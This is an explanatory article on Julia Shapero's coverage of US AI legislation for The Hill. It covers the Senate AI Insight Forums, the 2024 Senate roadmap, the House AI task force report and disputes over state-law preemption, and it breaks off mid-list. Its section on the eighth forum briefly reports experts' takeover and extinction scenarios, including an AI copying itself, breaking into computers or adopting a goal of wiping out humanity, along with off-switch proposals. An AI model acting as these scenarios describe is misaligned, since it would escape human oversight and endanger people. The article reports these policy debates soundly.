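# Julia Shapero's coverage of Congress and AI law, from the Senate AI Insight Forums to the bills of 2026

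## Julia Shapero's reporting and how Congress makes AI law

Julia Shapero is a business and technology reporter at The Hill, a Washington news outlet that covers Congress and the White House. She covers the politics of artificial intelligence, including who wants to regulate it, who objects, and whether a proposal has the votes. Much of this work appears in The Hill's Technology newsletter.

Congress has been trying to write rules for AI for most of the time Julia Shapero has covered it. In late 2023 senators held nine closed-door meetings with invited experts, called the AI Insight Forums, and four of those senators published a policy roadmap in May 2024. In 2025 the Senate rejected a proposed moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for some years. In June 2026 two House members released a draft of a national framework. Congress has passed a law against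 sexually explicit deepfakes, but not a comprehensive bill that sets general rules for AI. Most of these events reached the public through short news reports written the same day, and how reliable such reports are depends on how the reporters put them together.

### Career and bylines

According to The Hill's staff page, Shapero covers the politics of technology and cryptocurrency, including AI, social media, antitrust lawsuits and crypto regulation. She previously reported breaking news for The Hill and Axios. She is from San Diego, studied political science at UCLA and earned a master's degree in journalism from Northwestern University's Medill School, focusing on politics, policy and foreign affairs. While at Medill, she covered Congress and elections for several outlets, including USA Today and United Press International.

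The same page lists her as the Technology newsletter's author, but its byline has changed several times. In July 2023 Rebecca Klar and Ines Kagubare shared the byline. They reported that senators left their first classified briefing on AI more worried than before and without a clear plan for legislation. The Insight Forums began two months later. No AI article from 2023 with Shapero's byline has turned up, so her colleagues probably covered the forums instead of her.

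Shapero's byline appears by May 2024, when Klar and Shapero (2024) covered the Senate roadmap. For much of 2025, hers was the only byline. The Hill's newsletter index credits her alone with all ten issues it lists between September 26 and October 23. By March 2026 she was sharing a byline again, and Shapero and Nazzaro (2026) covered the White House's proposals for federal AI legislation. Miranda Nazzaro joined in 2023 as a breaking-news reporter, according to The Hill, and also covers AI.

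Shapero's signature on the newsletter doesn't always mean that she reported its lead story. She alone signed the December 2025 issue *Virginia's 'data center alley' gives glimpse into America's AI future*, but her colleagues Surina Venkat and Lee Ann Anderson reported the lead story. The byline on the full article is a better guide to who reported a story.

### How she builds a report

*‘We have no peers’*, The Hill's late September 2025 article on California's AI bills, is a fair example of Shapero's method. QOSHE, a website that reposts journalists' work, lists its copy under her name, and The Hill's index credits her with the newsletter version.

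California's legislature had passed several AI bills, and Governor Gavin Newsom had yet to sign the most closely watched, S.B. 53. It would require developers of large frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Shapero turns this modest news into a national story by setting it against the Republican push in Washington for preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

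She quotes nine people and companies. Four of them lean toward letting California act:

- Newsom, who says the bill strikes the right balance
- the AI company Anthropic, which had endorsed it
- Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who had opposed a tougher state bill a year earlier
- Matt Calkins, chief executive of the software company Appian, who would have preferred federal rules but no longer expected Washington to take the lead

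Four, however, favor limits on state AI laws. White House adviser Sriram Krishnan and Representative Kevin Kiley, a California Republican, don't want California setting rules for the whole country. Senator Ted Cruz insists that the moratorium is "not dead at all." OpenAI warns Newsom that the state could end up with an AI version of its environmental review law, which critics blame for slowing construction.

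The ninth source, the policy analyst Andrew Lokay, makes the article's main causal argument. He says companies may find it simpler to follow California's rules everywhere than to run two systems, which would in effect make those rules a national standard. He adds that this prospect could give the preemption campaign more momentum, though he still sees many obstacles.

Shapero does not say who is right or test the competing claims. She gives no estimate of what compliance would cost, cites no independent researcher on whether publishing a risk framework makes a catastrophe less likely, and covers the contents of S.B. 53 in a single sentence. These omissions are not unusual in political reporting, but they mean that the article is good evidence of who stood where in September 2025 while offering little on whether the bill was a good idea.

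Shapero makes some judgments in her reporting. She writes that a federal framework "still appears far off," citing Congress's repeated failures on children's online safety and digital privacy. That judgment held up, since Congress had still not passed a comprehensive law by July 2026, nearly ten months later. She also describes S.B. 1047, the tougher bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, as "much more heavy-handed." That bill called for safety testing before a model's release and sought to make developers liable for severe harm. Its supporters would be unlikely to call it heavy-handed, and here the reporting edges toward opinion.

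One adjective is too little evidence to infer Shapero's personal views. None of the signed work discussed here states a position on how dangerous AI is. The Hill's newsletter puts submitted opinion pieces under a separate heading from the news. QOSHE lists her among its "Columnists," but the pieces under her name are news reporting.

Shapero is more cautious when a story is still developing. In a newsletter from the last days of the 2025 moratorium fight, she covered a deal between Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn over the provision. She wrote that it was unclear whether the deal would satisfy other Republican critics, and named three of them. The same sentence appears in The Hill's full report, *GOP senators reach deal on AI regulation ban*. Her caution was justified, since the deal fell apart within days.

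The newsletter version of an article can omit much of the original. The newsletter text of the California story stops after Kiley's remarks, leaving out five of the nine voices, the Republican split over the moratorium, the passage on Congress's record and the whole history of S.B. 1047. Someone who read only the newsletter would see California fighting the Republican Party. In the full article, both the Republicans and the AI companies are divided among themselves. The same caution applies to the 2024 roadmap and the 2026 House draft, because the text under Shapero's name is a newsletter summary that points to a longer report.

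### How much of her work concerns AI bills

Little of Julia Shapero's reporting in the spring of 2026 was about AI bills in Congress. QOSHE lists 50 items under her name from April 29 to about June 10, and only one is about such a bill, Senator Adam Schiff's proposal to require human involvement in the Pentagon's use of AI. The list is incomplete and lacks the June 4 newsletter, *House drops 300-page AI framework draft* (Shapero and Nazzaro, 2026), which covered the national framework. Including it makes two of 51 items, or about 4 percent.

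She writes far more about AI in general. About twenty of the fifty headlines or opening lines cover it, including stories on job losses, chip exports and the planned stock-market listings of OpenAI and Anthropic. Three items are about President Trump's executive order on AI, and eight are about prediction markets, where people bet on future events.

By comparison, five items in those six weeks covered a single Senate bill on cryptocurrency regulation, though two are newsletter issues that lead with articles also on the list. The most likely explanation is that the crypto bill was advancing. Senators were rushing to agree on its terms before the Banking Committee took it up, the committee approved it on May 14, and Shapero could then write about the remaining obstacles. The House AI text was a discussion draft, which its sponsors had published for comment before formally introducing a bill,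 so there was no vote to report.

Six weeks is a small sample, and a count from the summer of 2025, during the moratorium fight, might well look different. But the ten newsletters from that autumn show the same pattern. Only one has a headline about AI legislation, and that one, the California story, was mainly about state bills.

### The interview with Ted Lieu

Shapero also interviewed Representative Ted Lieu in public on December 3, 2025, at The Hill's half-day conference in Washington. Lieu, a California Democrat, had co-chaired the House's bipartisan task force on AI. The agenda of The Hill's *AI in America Summit* (2025) lists their fifteen-minute conversation, "How Congress Should Regulate AI," as the closing session. Shapero's other two sessions were on women at work and digital assets. Senator Mike Rounds, one of the four senators behind the Insight Forums, spoke with a different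 host.

Saxena (2025), in *California Rep. Calls for Guardrails as Preemption Fight Shapes AI Talks*, reported Lieu's remarks for Broadband Breakfast, and the photo caption confirms that Shapero interviewed him. Lieu said he did not oppose preemption as long as Congress replaced the state laws with a "reasonable standard": "It can't simply be replaced with nothing." More than 17 states were advancing laws on issues such as child safety and synthetic media. Lieu thought the resulting patchwork was inefficient, but that states were justified in acting while Congress had no framework of its own.

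Lieu was also preparing a comprehensive bill, which would gather proposals that already had support in both parties. He named transparency as one of the clearest areas of agreement, including rules to make clear when content is AI-generated. He worried that the Defense Department and academic researchers could use the most advanced models only if the developers let them, so he backed the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a federal project to provide computing power and data to government and universities.

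He was less convincing on jobs. He cited figures from the payroll company ADP showing that the private sector lost 32,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected a gain, and suggested that some firms were finding that nine people could do the work of ten. A single month's total can't separate AI's effect from everything else that affects hiring.

Saxena's report gives Lieu's answers without Shapero's questions, so it is a decent record of his position but doesn't show how hard she pressed him.

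### How a bill becomes law

A member of the House or Senate introduces a bill, which then goes to the committee that handles its subject, or to several if it is broad, as a general AI bill would be. A committee can hold hearings, amend the text and vote on whether to send the bill on. Most bills go no further than this stage. The Insight Forums were not part of this process because the senators there were not considering a bill.

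A bill that survives committee can go to a vote of the full chamber. The House can pass it with a simple majority, but the Senate usually needs 60 of its 100 votes to end debate before it can hold a final vote. Republicans held 53 Senate seats in 2025 and Democrats 47, according to The Texas Tribune (2025), so even a bill that every Republican supported needed seven Democrats to end debate. Both chambers must pass the same text before it goes to the president, who can sign or veto it. Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

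R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explains that reconciliation, a budget procedure that limits Senate debate, lets a bill pass by simple majority instead of with 60 votes. It is mainly used to change mandatory spending, revenue or the debt limit. Under the Byrd Rule, senators can challenge provisions that have no real bearing on the budget, and the Senate parliamentarian advises on whether a provision breaks the rule. In June 2025 the parliamentarian found that the moratorium did not break it.

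Reconciliation lets the majority party pass a bill without minority votes, but dissent within the majority can still defeat it. If all 47 Democrats opposed the moratorium, four Republicans could block it by joining them. Mintz's *Senate Strikes 10-Year State Law Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025) records that the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, then passed the rest of the budget bill only because Vice President Vance broke a tie.

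The other shortcut is to attach a measure to a must-pass bill, one that Congress is expected to pass every year. The usual example is the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets policy for the armed forces. It still needs 60 votes in the Senate, but few members want to vote down the defense bill over one unrelated provision. Supporters of the moratorium tried to attach it to the defense bill late in 2025. Lieu told Shapero's audience that the provision "was not going to get in."

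Preemption has been the main issue in these maneuvers. Supporters argue that a tangle of state rules will hold back innovation, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Opponents of the moratorium replied that it undermined consumer protection and intruded on the states' authority, according to Mintz. The effect of preemption depends largely on whether the federal rule is a floor or a ceiling. A floor is a minimum that every state must meet and any state may exceed, while a ceiling bars states from going further, so a weak federal ceiling leaves people with less protection than some states would have given them.

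Lieu drew this distinction in a later interview with Nazzaro for The Hill, in July 2026. The House draft would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years. In the account his office republished as *Lieu criticizes GOP colleagues for lack of strategy on AI* (2026), Lieu called a ceiling "a little dangerous" because nobody knows what AI will look like in two or three years, and said it would need to come with a very strong federal standard. Because of the 60-vote rule, Republicans who want to override state laws through an ordinary bill need Democratic votes, and Democrats who share Lieu's view will want federal rules in exchange.

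## What senators and experts said at the closed AI Insight Forums

Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat and then Senate majority leader, did not think ordinary hearings could produce a law on AI. He proposed an alternative on June 21, 2023, in a speech at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

The speech set out some aims and a process for turning them into law. Schumer called the aims the SAFE Innovation framework. Innovation came first, and the four letters stood for conditions he attached to it:

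- security, both for the country and for workers' jobs
- accountability for harms such as biased hiring or using artists' work without paying them
- foundations, meaning democratic institutions and especially elections
- explainability, so that users can learn why a system gave a particular answer

None of these was a rule that a company could follow. In the transcript that CSIS (2023) published, Schumer posed much of the framework as open questions that the forums were supposed to help answer, such as how much the government should spend and how to balance open and private AI systems.

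Schumer complained that in hearings each member asks questions for five minutes at a time, on different subjects, and that AI would have changed by the time Congress acted. In the forums, experts who disagreed would debate around one table, "doing years of work in a matter of months." His argument about speed is not very convincing, because he also said that committees would still develop the bills, which means the forums added a stage to the usual process. His better argument was that Congress had little experience with AI. Lawmakers have a long record on health care and labor to build on, but with AI, he said, even experts weren't sure which questions to ask.

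### How a session worked

Schumer hosted the forums with two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana, and a fellow Democrat, Martin Heinrich of New Mexico. In *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others*, Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press that each guest at the first forum had three minutes to speak on a topic of their choice, and that Schumer and Rounds then led a group discussion. Other senators could listen but not ask questions. Several later sessions lasted only two hours.

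The topics below follow the list later published by the four hosts, who called themselves the Senate AI Working Group. The guest numbers come from *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023), a detailed record of the series for the website Tech Policy Press.

| Forum | Date in 2023 | Topic | Guests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | September 13 | Opening session | 22 |
| 2 | October 24 | Innovation | 21 |
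| 3 | November 1 | The workforce | 15 |
| 4 | November 1 | High-impact uses, such as health care and finance | 16 |
| 5 | November 8 | Elections and democracy | 18 |
| 6 | November 8 | Privacy and liability | 16 |
| 7 | November 29 | Transparency, explainability, intellectual property and copyright | 19 |
| 8 | December 6 | Long-term risks and "doomsday scenarios" | 17 |
| 9 | December 6 | National security | 21 |

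That makes 165 places, though a few people came twice. More than 60 senators attended the first forum, but Miller names only Tammy Baldwin and Alex Padilla at the eighth, in addition to the hosts. Bill Cassidy of Louisiana is the only Republican besides Rounds and Young on her lists for the last five forums, which was a bad sign for a bill that would need 60 votes.

Attendance may understate the interest, however. Mike Capps, chief executive of the AI company Howso and a guest at the seventh forum, saw around 80 congressional staffers taking notes and senators dropping in to listen. He described this to Lazzaro (2023) in *2023's most pleasant surprise*, Fortune's look back at the forums.

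### The first forum

The Hill covered the opening session in *Tech CEOs, senators talk risks of AI, need for ‘safeguards’* (2023). A copy on its site has no byline, only a note that Mychael Schnell contributed.

The panel of 22 included Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and the heads of Google, Microsoft and Meta. Schumer told reporters afterward that he had asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and that everyone in the room had raised their hands.

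A guest who said yes could have had in mind anything from a labeling rule for election ads to a licensing agency, so the yes answers are weak evidence of agreement on policy. The Hill found no clear consensus on which rules to adopt or which agency should enforce them. Axios (2023) reported that the idea of a new agency came up often. Schumer said the idea had support in the room but did not endorse it himself.

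Attendees gave Jalonick and O'Brien a partial account of the discussion. Musk and former Google chief Eric Schmidt raised existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg brought up open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. IBM's Arvind Krishna opposed the licenses that some other companies favored. Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher and the only academic invited, tried to draw attention to harms already happening.

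The show of hands is also weak evidence of how senators would vote. That week Communications Daily (2023) found two Republicans leaning different ways on licensing. Josh Hawley of Missouri thought it could be "sensible" if it made companies' operations more transparent. Marco Rubio of Florida worried that American licenses would not bind companies in China and could put the United States at a disadvantage. Young, one of the hosts, said he was there largely to make sure Congress acted, but no more broadly than it had to.

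Senators admitted they had a lot to learn. "I don't pretend to understand it," said Debbie Stabenow, the third-ranking Senate Democrat, while Angus King of Maine called the event "Schumer University." These remarks support Schumer's argument that lawmakers needed some teaching before they could legislate.

### Objections to the format

Critics objected to the guest list before the first forum began. Lazzaro (2023) reported in *The U.S. government is getting serious about understanding A.I* that Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, said it was the group to assemble when staffers want "pictures with tech industry AI celebrities." Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit critical of the industry, put the guests' combined net worth at $550 billion. Schumer called the guests "a very balanced group" in his *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate’s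 Inaugural AI Insight Forum*. By Miller's count, around 60 percent of them were well-known figures from tech companies.

Senators in both parties objected to the closed meeting. Hawley called it "the biggest gathering of monopolists since the Gilded Age" and said it should have been a public hearing (Confino, 2023, *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy*). Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, did not see why the organizers had barred the press, and complained that senators could not ask questions.

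Schumer replied that the subject was technical enough to require experts, and compared the process to the one behind the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidized American chipmaking. His reply didn't explain why the public couldn't listen. In The Hill's *Senate AI co-chairman says action this year unlikely* (2023), Rounds said the new format was meant to get guests to share as much information as possible.

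Capps made the best case for holding the forums in private. He told Lazzaro that the senators who came wanted to learn and that nobody was trying to create a partisan moment for television. That is a reasonable argument for keeping cameras out, but a weaker one for not releasing a transcript afterward.

The complaint about executives became somewhat less justified as the series went on. Of the first 108 guests, 44 came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society (which includes unions in Miller's count), and 14 from academia. The national security forum was less balanced. Its 21 guests came mostly from technology and defense, with only two civil society groups and one union represented, and many of the technology guests wanted the government to "make big bets on AI."

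Hawley also doubted that any of this would lead to a vote. In June he had told Axios, in *Scoop* (2023), that Schumer's record on social media legislation justified skepticism. After the first forum he made the same point about antitrust bills aimed at large tech companies: "He talks about it constantly and does nothing about it." According to NTD, Schumer had declined to bring those bills to the floor that January because he said they lacked the votes. Without a vote, it is hard to know whether he was right. Schumer responded to impatience over AI by saying that moving too fast "can ruin things."

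On December 13, a week after the last forums, Hawley asked the Senate to pass his AI bill by unanimous consent. The bill would have clarified that Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what users post, does not protect companies from claims over generative AI. Hawley's office announced that the request had failed in *Hawley’s Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable* (2023). Because a single objection can block such a request, the failure is poor evidence against Schumer.

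### What the guests argued about

Young said in late November that he was "frankly a little surprised" by how little disagreement he had found over government's role and the protection of workers. Capps also saw no arguments among the senators, though he did see panelists argue. Miller's interviews and the guests' written statements contain many such disputes.

At the elections forum, the civil rights lawyer Damon Hewitt wanted a law requiring tests of AI tools before and after release. Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian Cato Institute replied that existing laws already covered many of the concerns, such as voter intimidation.

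On liability, Mackenzie Arnold of the Legal Priorities Project argued that Section 230 should not cover generative AI, because such systems create their own content. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, wanted Congress to amend the law to protect AI developers.

At the seventh forum, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA asked for a federal right for people to control their own voice and likeness. The Motion Picture Association wanted stronger free-speech protections before it would support the draft bill on the subject.

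Senators at a forum seemed to agree, perhaps because they did not have to choose a side on questions like these, which a bill has to settle.

### The eighth forum and "doomsday scenarios"

Senator Chuck Schumer's office published papers from 15 of the 17 guests in *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* and described them as statements made at the forum. That description is misleading because the papers were written beforehand. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe, wrote in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023) that guests had to submit up to five pages before the event. His paper is dated November 29, a week before the forum. The two-hour forum had time for about seven minutes per guest, even if the senators said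 nothing. The papers are good evidence of what each guest wanted from Congress, but not of what the senators heard.

Schumer's published remarks have the same limitation. His *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023) asks for "specific policy solutions" but does not mention the question people remembered best. According to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year*, he began by asking the guests for their "p(doom)," the probability that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) would be disastrous for humanity. People in the room told Axios this, and Schumer confirmed that the topic came up.

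Bourgon told Miller his number was in the double digits. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, said several guests had answered zero, and that they were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in AI. His account is hard to check because no list of the answers is public, and he was a party to the argument.

#### Bengio, Bourgon and Casado

Yoshua Bengio, a University of Montreal professor who shared the Turing Award in computing for his work on deep learning, wanted to regulate advanced AI like a new drug. His *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) proposed requiring companies to show that a potentially dangerous system was safe before fully training or deploying it. A regulator would hold an off-switch and decide whether companies could release powerful models as open source. Bengio also wanted several publicly funded nonprofit labs in different democracies,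 so that if one lost control of an AI, the others could help defend against it.

Bourgon went further in his *Written statement* (2023), warning that human extinction was the most likely result of building smarter-than-human AI before anyone knew how to align it with what people want. He asked for mandatory tests for dangerous capabilities, a registry of advanced AI chips, and a federal office with the power to license the most advanced AI development. He also wanted the United States to lead a coalition of countries that would not build such systems until scientists agreed it was safe. President Biden's executive order required companies to report test results, but Bourgon noted that it was unclear whether they had to run the tests. If they didn't, a company could avoid bad results by not testing.

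Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, opposed most of this. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), he called "AI doomerism" itself a threat because it could lead to misguided rules. He argued that licensing would help the largest companies keep out startups and that slowing down would help China. He wanted Congress to protect open-source AI, which many outsiders can check for flaws.

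Bengio opposed releasing the most powerful models openly, more because people could misuse them than because they might have undiscovered flaws. He pointed out that a few hundred dollars had been enough to strip the safety protections from Meta's Llama 2, and nobody can recall a model once it is on countless computers. Casado does not answer this argument in his paper.

Casado also falsely claimed that the industry had "solved" the problem of AI being a black box whose reasoning nobody can explain. Russell and Bourgon both wrote that the inner workings of these systems remained a mystery. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, whose company was working on the problem, called it "very difficult" in his *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (2023). Because the forum was closed, the public can't know whether anyone there corrected Casado.

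#### Where the others stood

Andrew Ng, who runs the investment firm AI Fund, wanted Congress to regulate uses of AI, such as medical devices, and leave the underlying technology alone. In *AI is a General Purpose Technology with numerous beneficial uses*, he put the risk of an AI takeover causing extinction within a century at one in ten million. He got there by multiplying three guesses:

- a 0.1 percent chance that a leading system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity
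- a 1 percent chance that other AI systems fail to catch or stop it
- a 1 percent chance that it gains the means to do so

Ng admitted that his assumptions were debatable and offered the calculation as an illustration. The result is only as reliable as the guessed probabilities, and raising each to 10 percent makes it one in a thousand. Ng still asked Congress to require more transparency from the largest platforms and to fund agencies to study the risks.

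Janet Haven, who leads the research institute Data & Society, saw no evidence that justified prioritizing the risk of extinction. In *Written Statement of Janet Haven* (2023), she asked for laws on existing harms, such as biased medical treatment and wrongful denials of benefits. She also wanted mandatory testing, partly because it would help identify future dangers. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), Russell proposed requiring developers to prove that their systems could not cross certain "red lines," such as copying themselves or breaking into other computers.

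Kaplan offered Anthropic's responsible scaling policy as a prototype for regulation but did not ask for a particular law. The policy ties safety requirements to how dangerous a model could be.

Haven could therefore support required testing alongside Bengio and Bourgon, despite disagreeing with them about extinction. Of all the ideas in these papers, required testing looks like the best basis for a bill.

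The papers can also give a wrong impression of the debate. Casado and Ng warned of regulatory capture, in which big companies use regulation to keep out competitors, but attendees told Miller that the room had quickly dismissed that idea. Schumer told Axios that some guests were less alarmed about catastrophe than he had expected.

His *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023) listed four points he thought everyone could agree on: AI could do great good or harm, competition among open-source developers could help safety, Congress should create and enforce guardrails, and the government should support alignment research. He left out licensing, the off-switch and who should have to prove that a system is safe.

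When the ninth forum closed that afternoon, Schumer called the effort "exceedingly ambitious" and warned that legislation might not cover every issue, in nearly the same words he had used in June. Rounds told Axios that the hosts were considering "five or six" bills. He wouldn't name them, because he thought committees would be more willing to work on the ideas if the hosts didn't claim them as their own. The hosts published their recommendations in a roadmap the following May.

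## What the Senate roadmap and the House task force recommended

The Insight Forums have no public transcript, but the two reports that followed are public. Four senators signed the first and 24 House members signed the second, so each shows what a bipartisan group was willing to recommend.

### The Senate roadmap

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published its roadmap on May 15, 2024. Recommendations fill 16 of its 31 pages, and most of the others list forum attendees.

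Its most specific request was for money. The group wanted federal spending on non-defense AI to reach at least $32 billion a year "as soon as possible." It took the figure from the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to advise it. To get there faster, it asked the Senate Appropriations Committee to help draft an emergency spending bill. The priorities included:

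- AI research across several federal agencies
- parts of the CHIPS and Science Act that Congress had not fully funded
- the US AI Safety Institute, the government's AI testing body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)
- grants to help local election offices prepare for AI

The roadmap doesn't divide the $32 billion among these priorities. It also supports more money for defense AI but gives no figure.

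The roadmap is much less definite on regulation. It usually "encourages" committees to "consider" or "explore" something. A few requests are firmer, including support for a strong federal data privacy law and for legislation against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The privacy request names issues the law should address, such as data security and data brokers, but it doesn't say whether the law should override state privacy laws or let individuals sue companies, two questions that had held up privacy bills for years.

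The group started from the view that existing consumer protection and civil rights laws should apply to AI. The roadmap warns that an opaque AI system "may be unacceptable" where a law requires a clear understanding of how an automated system works. For example, a lender that has to tell applicants why it rejected them could have trouble using a model that nobody can explain. If committees found gaps in existing law, they could write requirements for particular high-risk uses.

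#### Testing, risk and liability

The working group encouraged companies to test their systems in detail and not to release any that fell short of industry standards, but it proposed no penalty for releasing them anyway. It asked committees to work out when requiring tests before release would be justified. This was less than several guests at the eighth forum had asked for, since they had told senators that the government should require testing.

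The roadmap favored deciding which systems need oversight by looking at what they can do. Other proposals relied on technical measures, such as the computing power used to train a model, or on what people use the system for. A computing threshold is easy to apply but can become outdated as developers learn to build stronger models with less computing power. Tests of capabilities measure the danger more directly, but only if the tests are good. The group recognized this problem and suggested that committees look for substitute measures where testing was inadequate.

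The group gave liability a single paragraph. It said it was difficult to assign legal responsibility when AI products act with varying degrees of autonomy, and asked committees to consider whether developers, deployers and users needed new or clearer standards. It did not say who should pay when an AI system causes harm, and it did not mention Section 230, the liability shield that forum guests had argued about.

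The Senate roadmap also recommended that committees study more speculative risks. They were to define artificial general intelligence, estimate its likelihood and dangers, and then develop a policy. They were also to consider when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, much as it does nuclear weapons data. The recommendations did not include licensing or Bengio's off-switch.

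#### How The Hill presented it

Klar and Shapero wrote in *What's included in Schumer's AI roadmap* that the document was "light on calls for specific regulations" and "seems to sidestep making any calls for new laws to regulate AI." This summary is fair but slightly too strong, given the roadmap's requests on privacy and child sexual abuse material. They also wrote in their newsletter that the $32 billion was to come "by 2026." The roadmap sets no such deadline, and the date probably comes from the commission's earlier report.

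The newsletter noted that some lawmakers and advocates had been calling for new laws. Bengio and Bourgon, for example, had asked for binding safety requirements at the eighth forum, but the roadmap by itself would not require companies to do anything. That restraint was closer to Ng's preference for regulating particular uses of AI, and it suited Young, one of the roadmap's four authors, who had wanted narrow legislation.

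Earlier that month, Schumer had answered the demand for a single large bill by saying the Senate would not wait for "one huge comprehensive plan" (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024, *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*). Committees would turn the recommendations into legislation, and he cited Senator Amy Klobuchar's work on AI in elections as an example that was almost ready.

On the day the roadmap came out, the Senate Rules Committee advanced two bills on AI in elections, but Klar and Shapero's newsletter reported that the vote split along party lines. Mitch McConnell, the Senate Republican leader, announced that he would oppose a bill to ban deceptive AI content about federal candidates, even though it had sponsors in both parties. The roadmap had avoided this dispute by encouraging watermarks and voluntary protections from companies.

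Schumer's reply reasonably describes who writes bills in the Senate, but it is a less satisfying defense of the roadmap, because the four senators could have said which rules they would vote for and left the drafting to committees.

### The House task force

House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries set up the House task force in February 2024 and each appointed 12 members. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, chaired it, with Rep. Ted Lieu as co-chair. *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (2026), from Lieu's office, lists members as far apart politically as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Darrell Issa. The members came from 20 House committees and consulted more than 100 experts.

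Some of them knew the subject unusually well. Obernolte was the only member of Congress with a graduate degree in AI, according to MeriTalk. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, was studying for a master's in machine learning at 74. Beyer estimated that about 30 House members followed AI closely and said it was "naive" to expect all 435 to understand it.

The task force published its 273-page report on December 17, 2024. It contains 66 key findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters, according to a passage from the report quoted in *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024). NOTUS reported in *The Long-Awaited House AI Report Has Lots of Recommendations* that all the members voted to adopt it.

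The Hill covered the report's release in *House task force releases sweeping end-of-year report on AI*. The copy on its site has no byline, so there is no good reason to credit Shapero with it.

#### Principles and rules by sector

The report broadly recommended that Congress move gradually, encourage innovation, concentrate on demonstrable harms, and keep humans involved in high-stakes decisions. Fox News' *House AI task force says 'unreasonable' to expect immediate congressional action* quoted the report's call for "a flexible sectoral regulatory framework," which would leave AI rules mostly to the agencies that already oversee each industry.

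Under this approach, the Food and Drug Administration would regulate AI in medical devices, and other agencies would regulate it in their own fields. Obernolte told reporters, according to The Hill, that the United States should not create "a brand new bureaucracy and a universal licensing requirement" for AI. He thought existing regulators had the necessary experience but would need technical staff and testing standards from the federal government.

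The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan House Task Force Report on AI* (2024) said the task force's findings closely matched the group's call for a "sector-specific, risk-based approach." Beyer also wanted a "light touch," but he told Federal News Network that it was unacceptable to leave criminals and terrorists free to use AI without any regulation.

The sector approach works best when an AI system has one clear use. A general-purpose model can answer a medical question, write a loan decision and help with a biology experiment, and no single industry regulator oversees all three. The Senate roadmap suits such a model better because it focuses on what the model can do. The House report did ask Congress to evaluate the risk that AI could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. But it found little evidence for restricting open models, which was closer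 to Casado's position at the forums than to Bengio's.

#### What it said on preemption

In its report, the task force described preemption as a tool Congress could use but warned that it raised complicated legal and policy questions. The task force recommended a study of the AI rules that already applied in different sectors, without taking a side on preemption.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who wanted Congress to deal with the growing number of state AI laws, argued that this was inadequate in the podcast *Adam Thierer on the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI's Report* (Frazier, Thierer and Patja, 2024). His complaint was justified in one respect, since a business planning for conflicting state laws would learn little from the report about what Congress intended to do. But the task force might not have voted unanimously for a firmer position on preemption, which divided members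 of both parties the following year.

The report was fairly open about these limits, and Fox News quoted its statement that many significant issues "were not fully explored." On copyright, The Hill reported that the task force's members said it was unclear whether new legislation was needed, but still recommended that Congress clarify intellectual property law. This left the dispute between artists and AI companies unsettled, since both could support the recommendation while wanting opposite clarifications.

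### What happened to the recommendations

The report came out with only a few working days left in that Congress. Jeffries had hoped to include AI legislation in the year-end government funding bill. Then Elon Musk and President-elect Trump rejected the first version of the deal, and the final compromise dropped several technology measures (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2024 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2025).

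The task force's work ended with its report. Ami Bera, a California Democrat on the task force, had told NOTUS that he wanted it to continue or become a more formal committee. By late May 2025, Johnson had not appointed a successor to the task force.

Beyer, who gave the clearest account of what had happened to the bills, said all 24 members had endorsed 14 proposals. Some had cleared committee, he said, but none had reached a vote of the full House. Nextgov's *House AI Task Force member optimistic Congress will move on group's recs* quotes his explanation, "for strange but real reasons," but does not include the reasons. Neither Nextgov nor MeriTalk, which covered the same event, lists the 14 bills, so Beyer's count is hard to check, though as a task force member he was in a good position to know.

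#### The CREATE AI Act

Beyer named one proposal, the CREATE AI Act, which he called "wildly bipartisan." It would make the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource permanent, which the National Science Foundation had launched as a two-year pilot in January 2024. Lieu later praised the project in his interview with Shapero. Obernolte argued that without the bill, advanced research might happen only inside large companies that could afford the computing.

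Committees have approved the bill in two successive Congresses, but it has not become law:

- In May 2024 the Senate roadmap asked Congress to pass it and fund the project.
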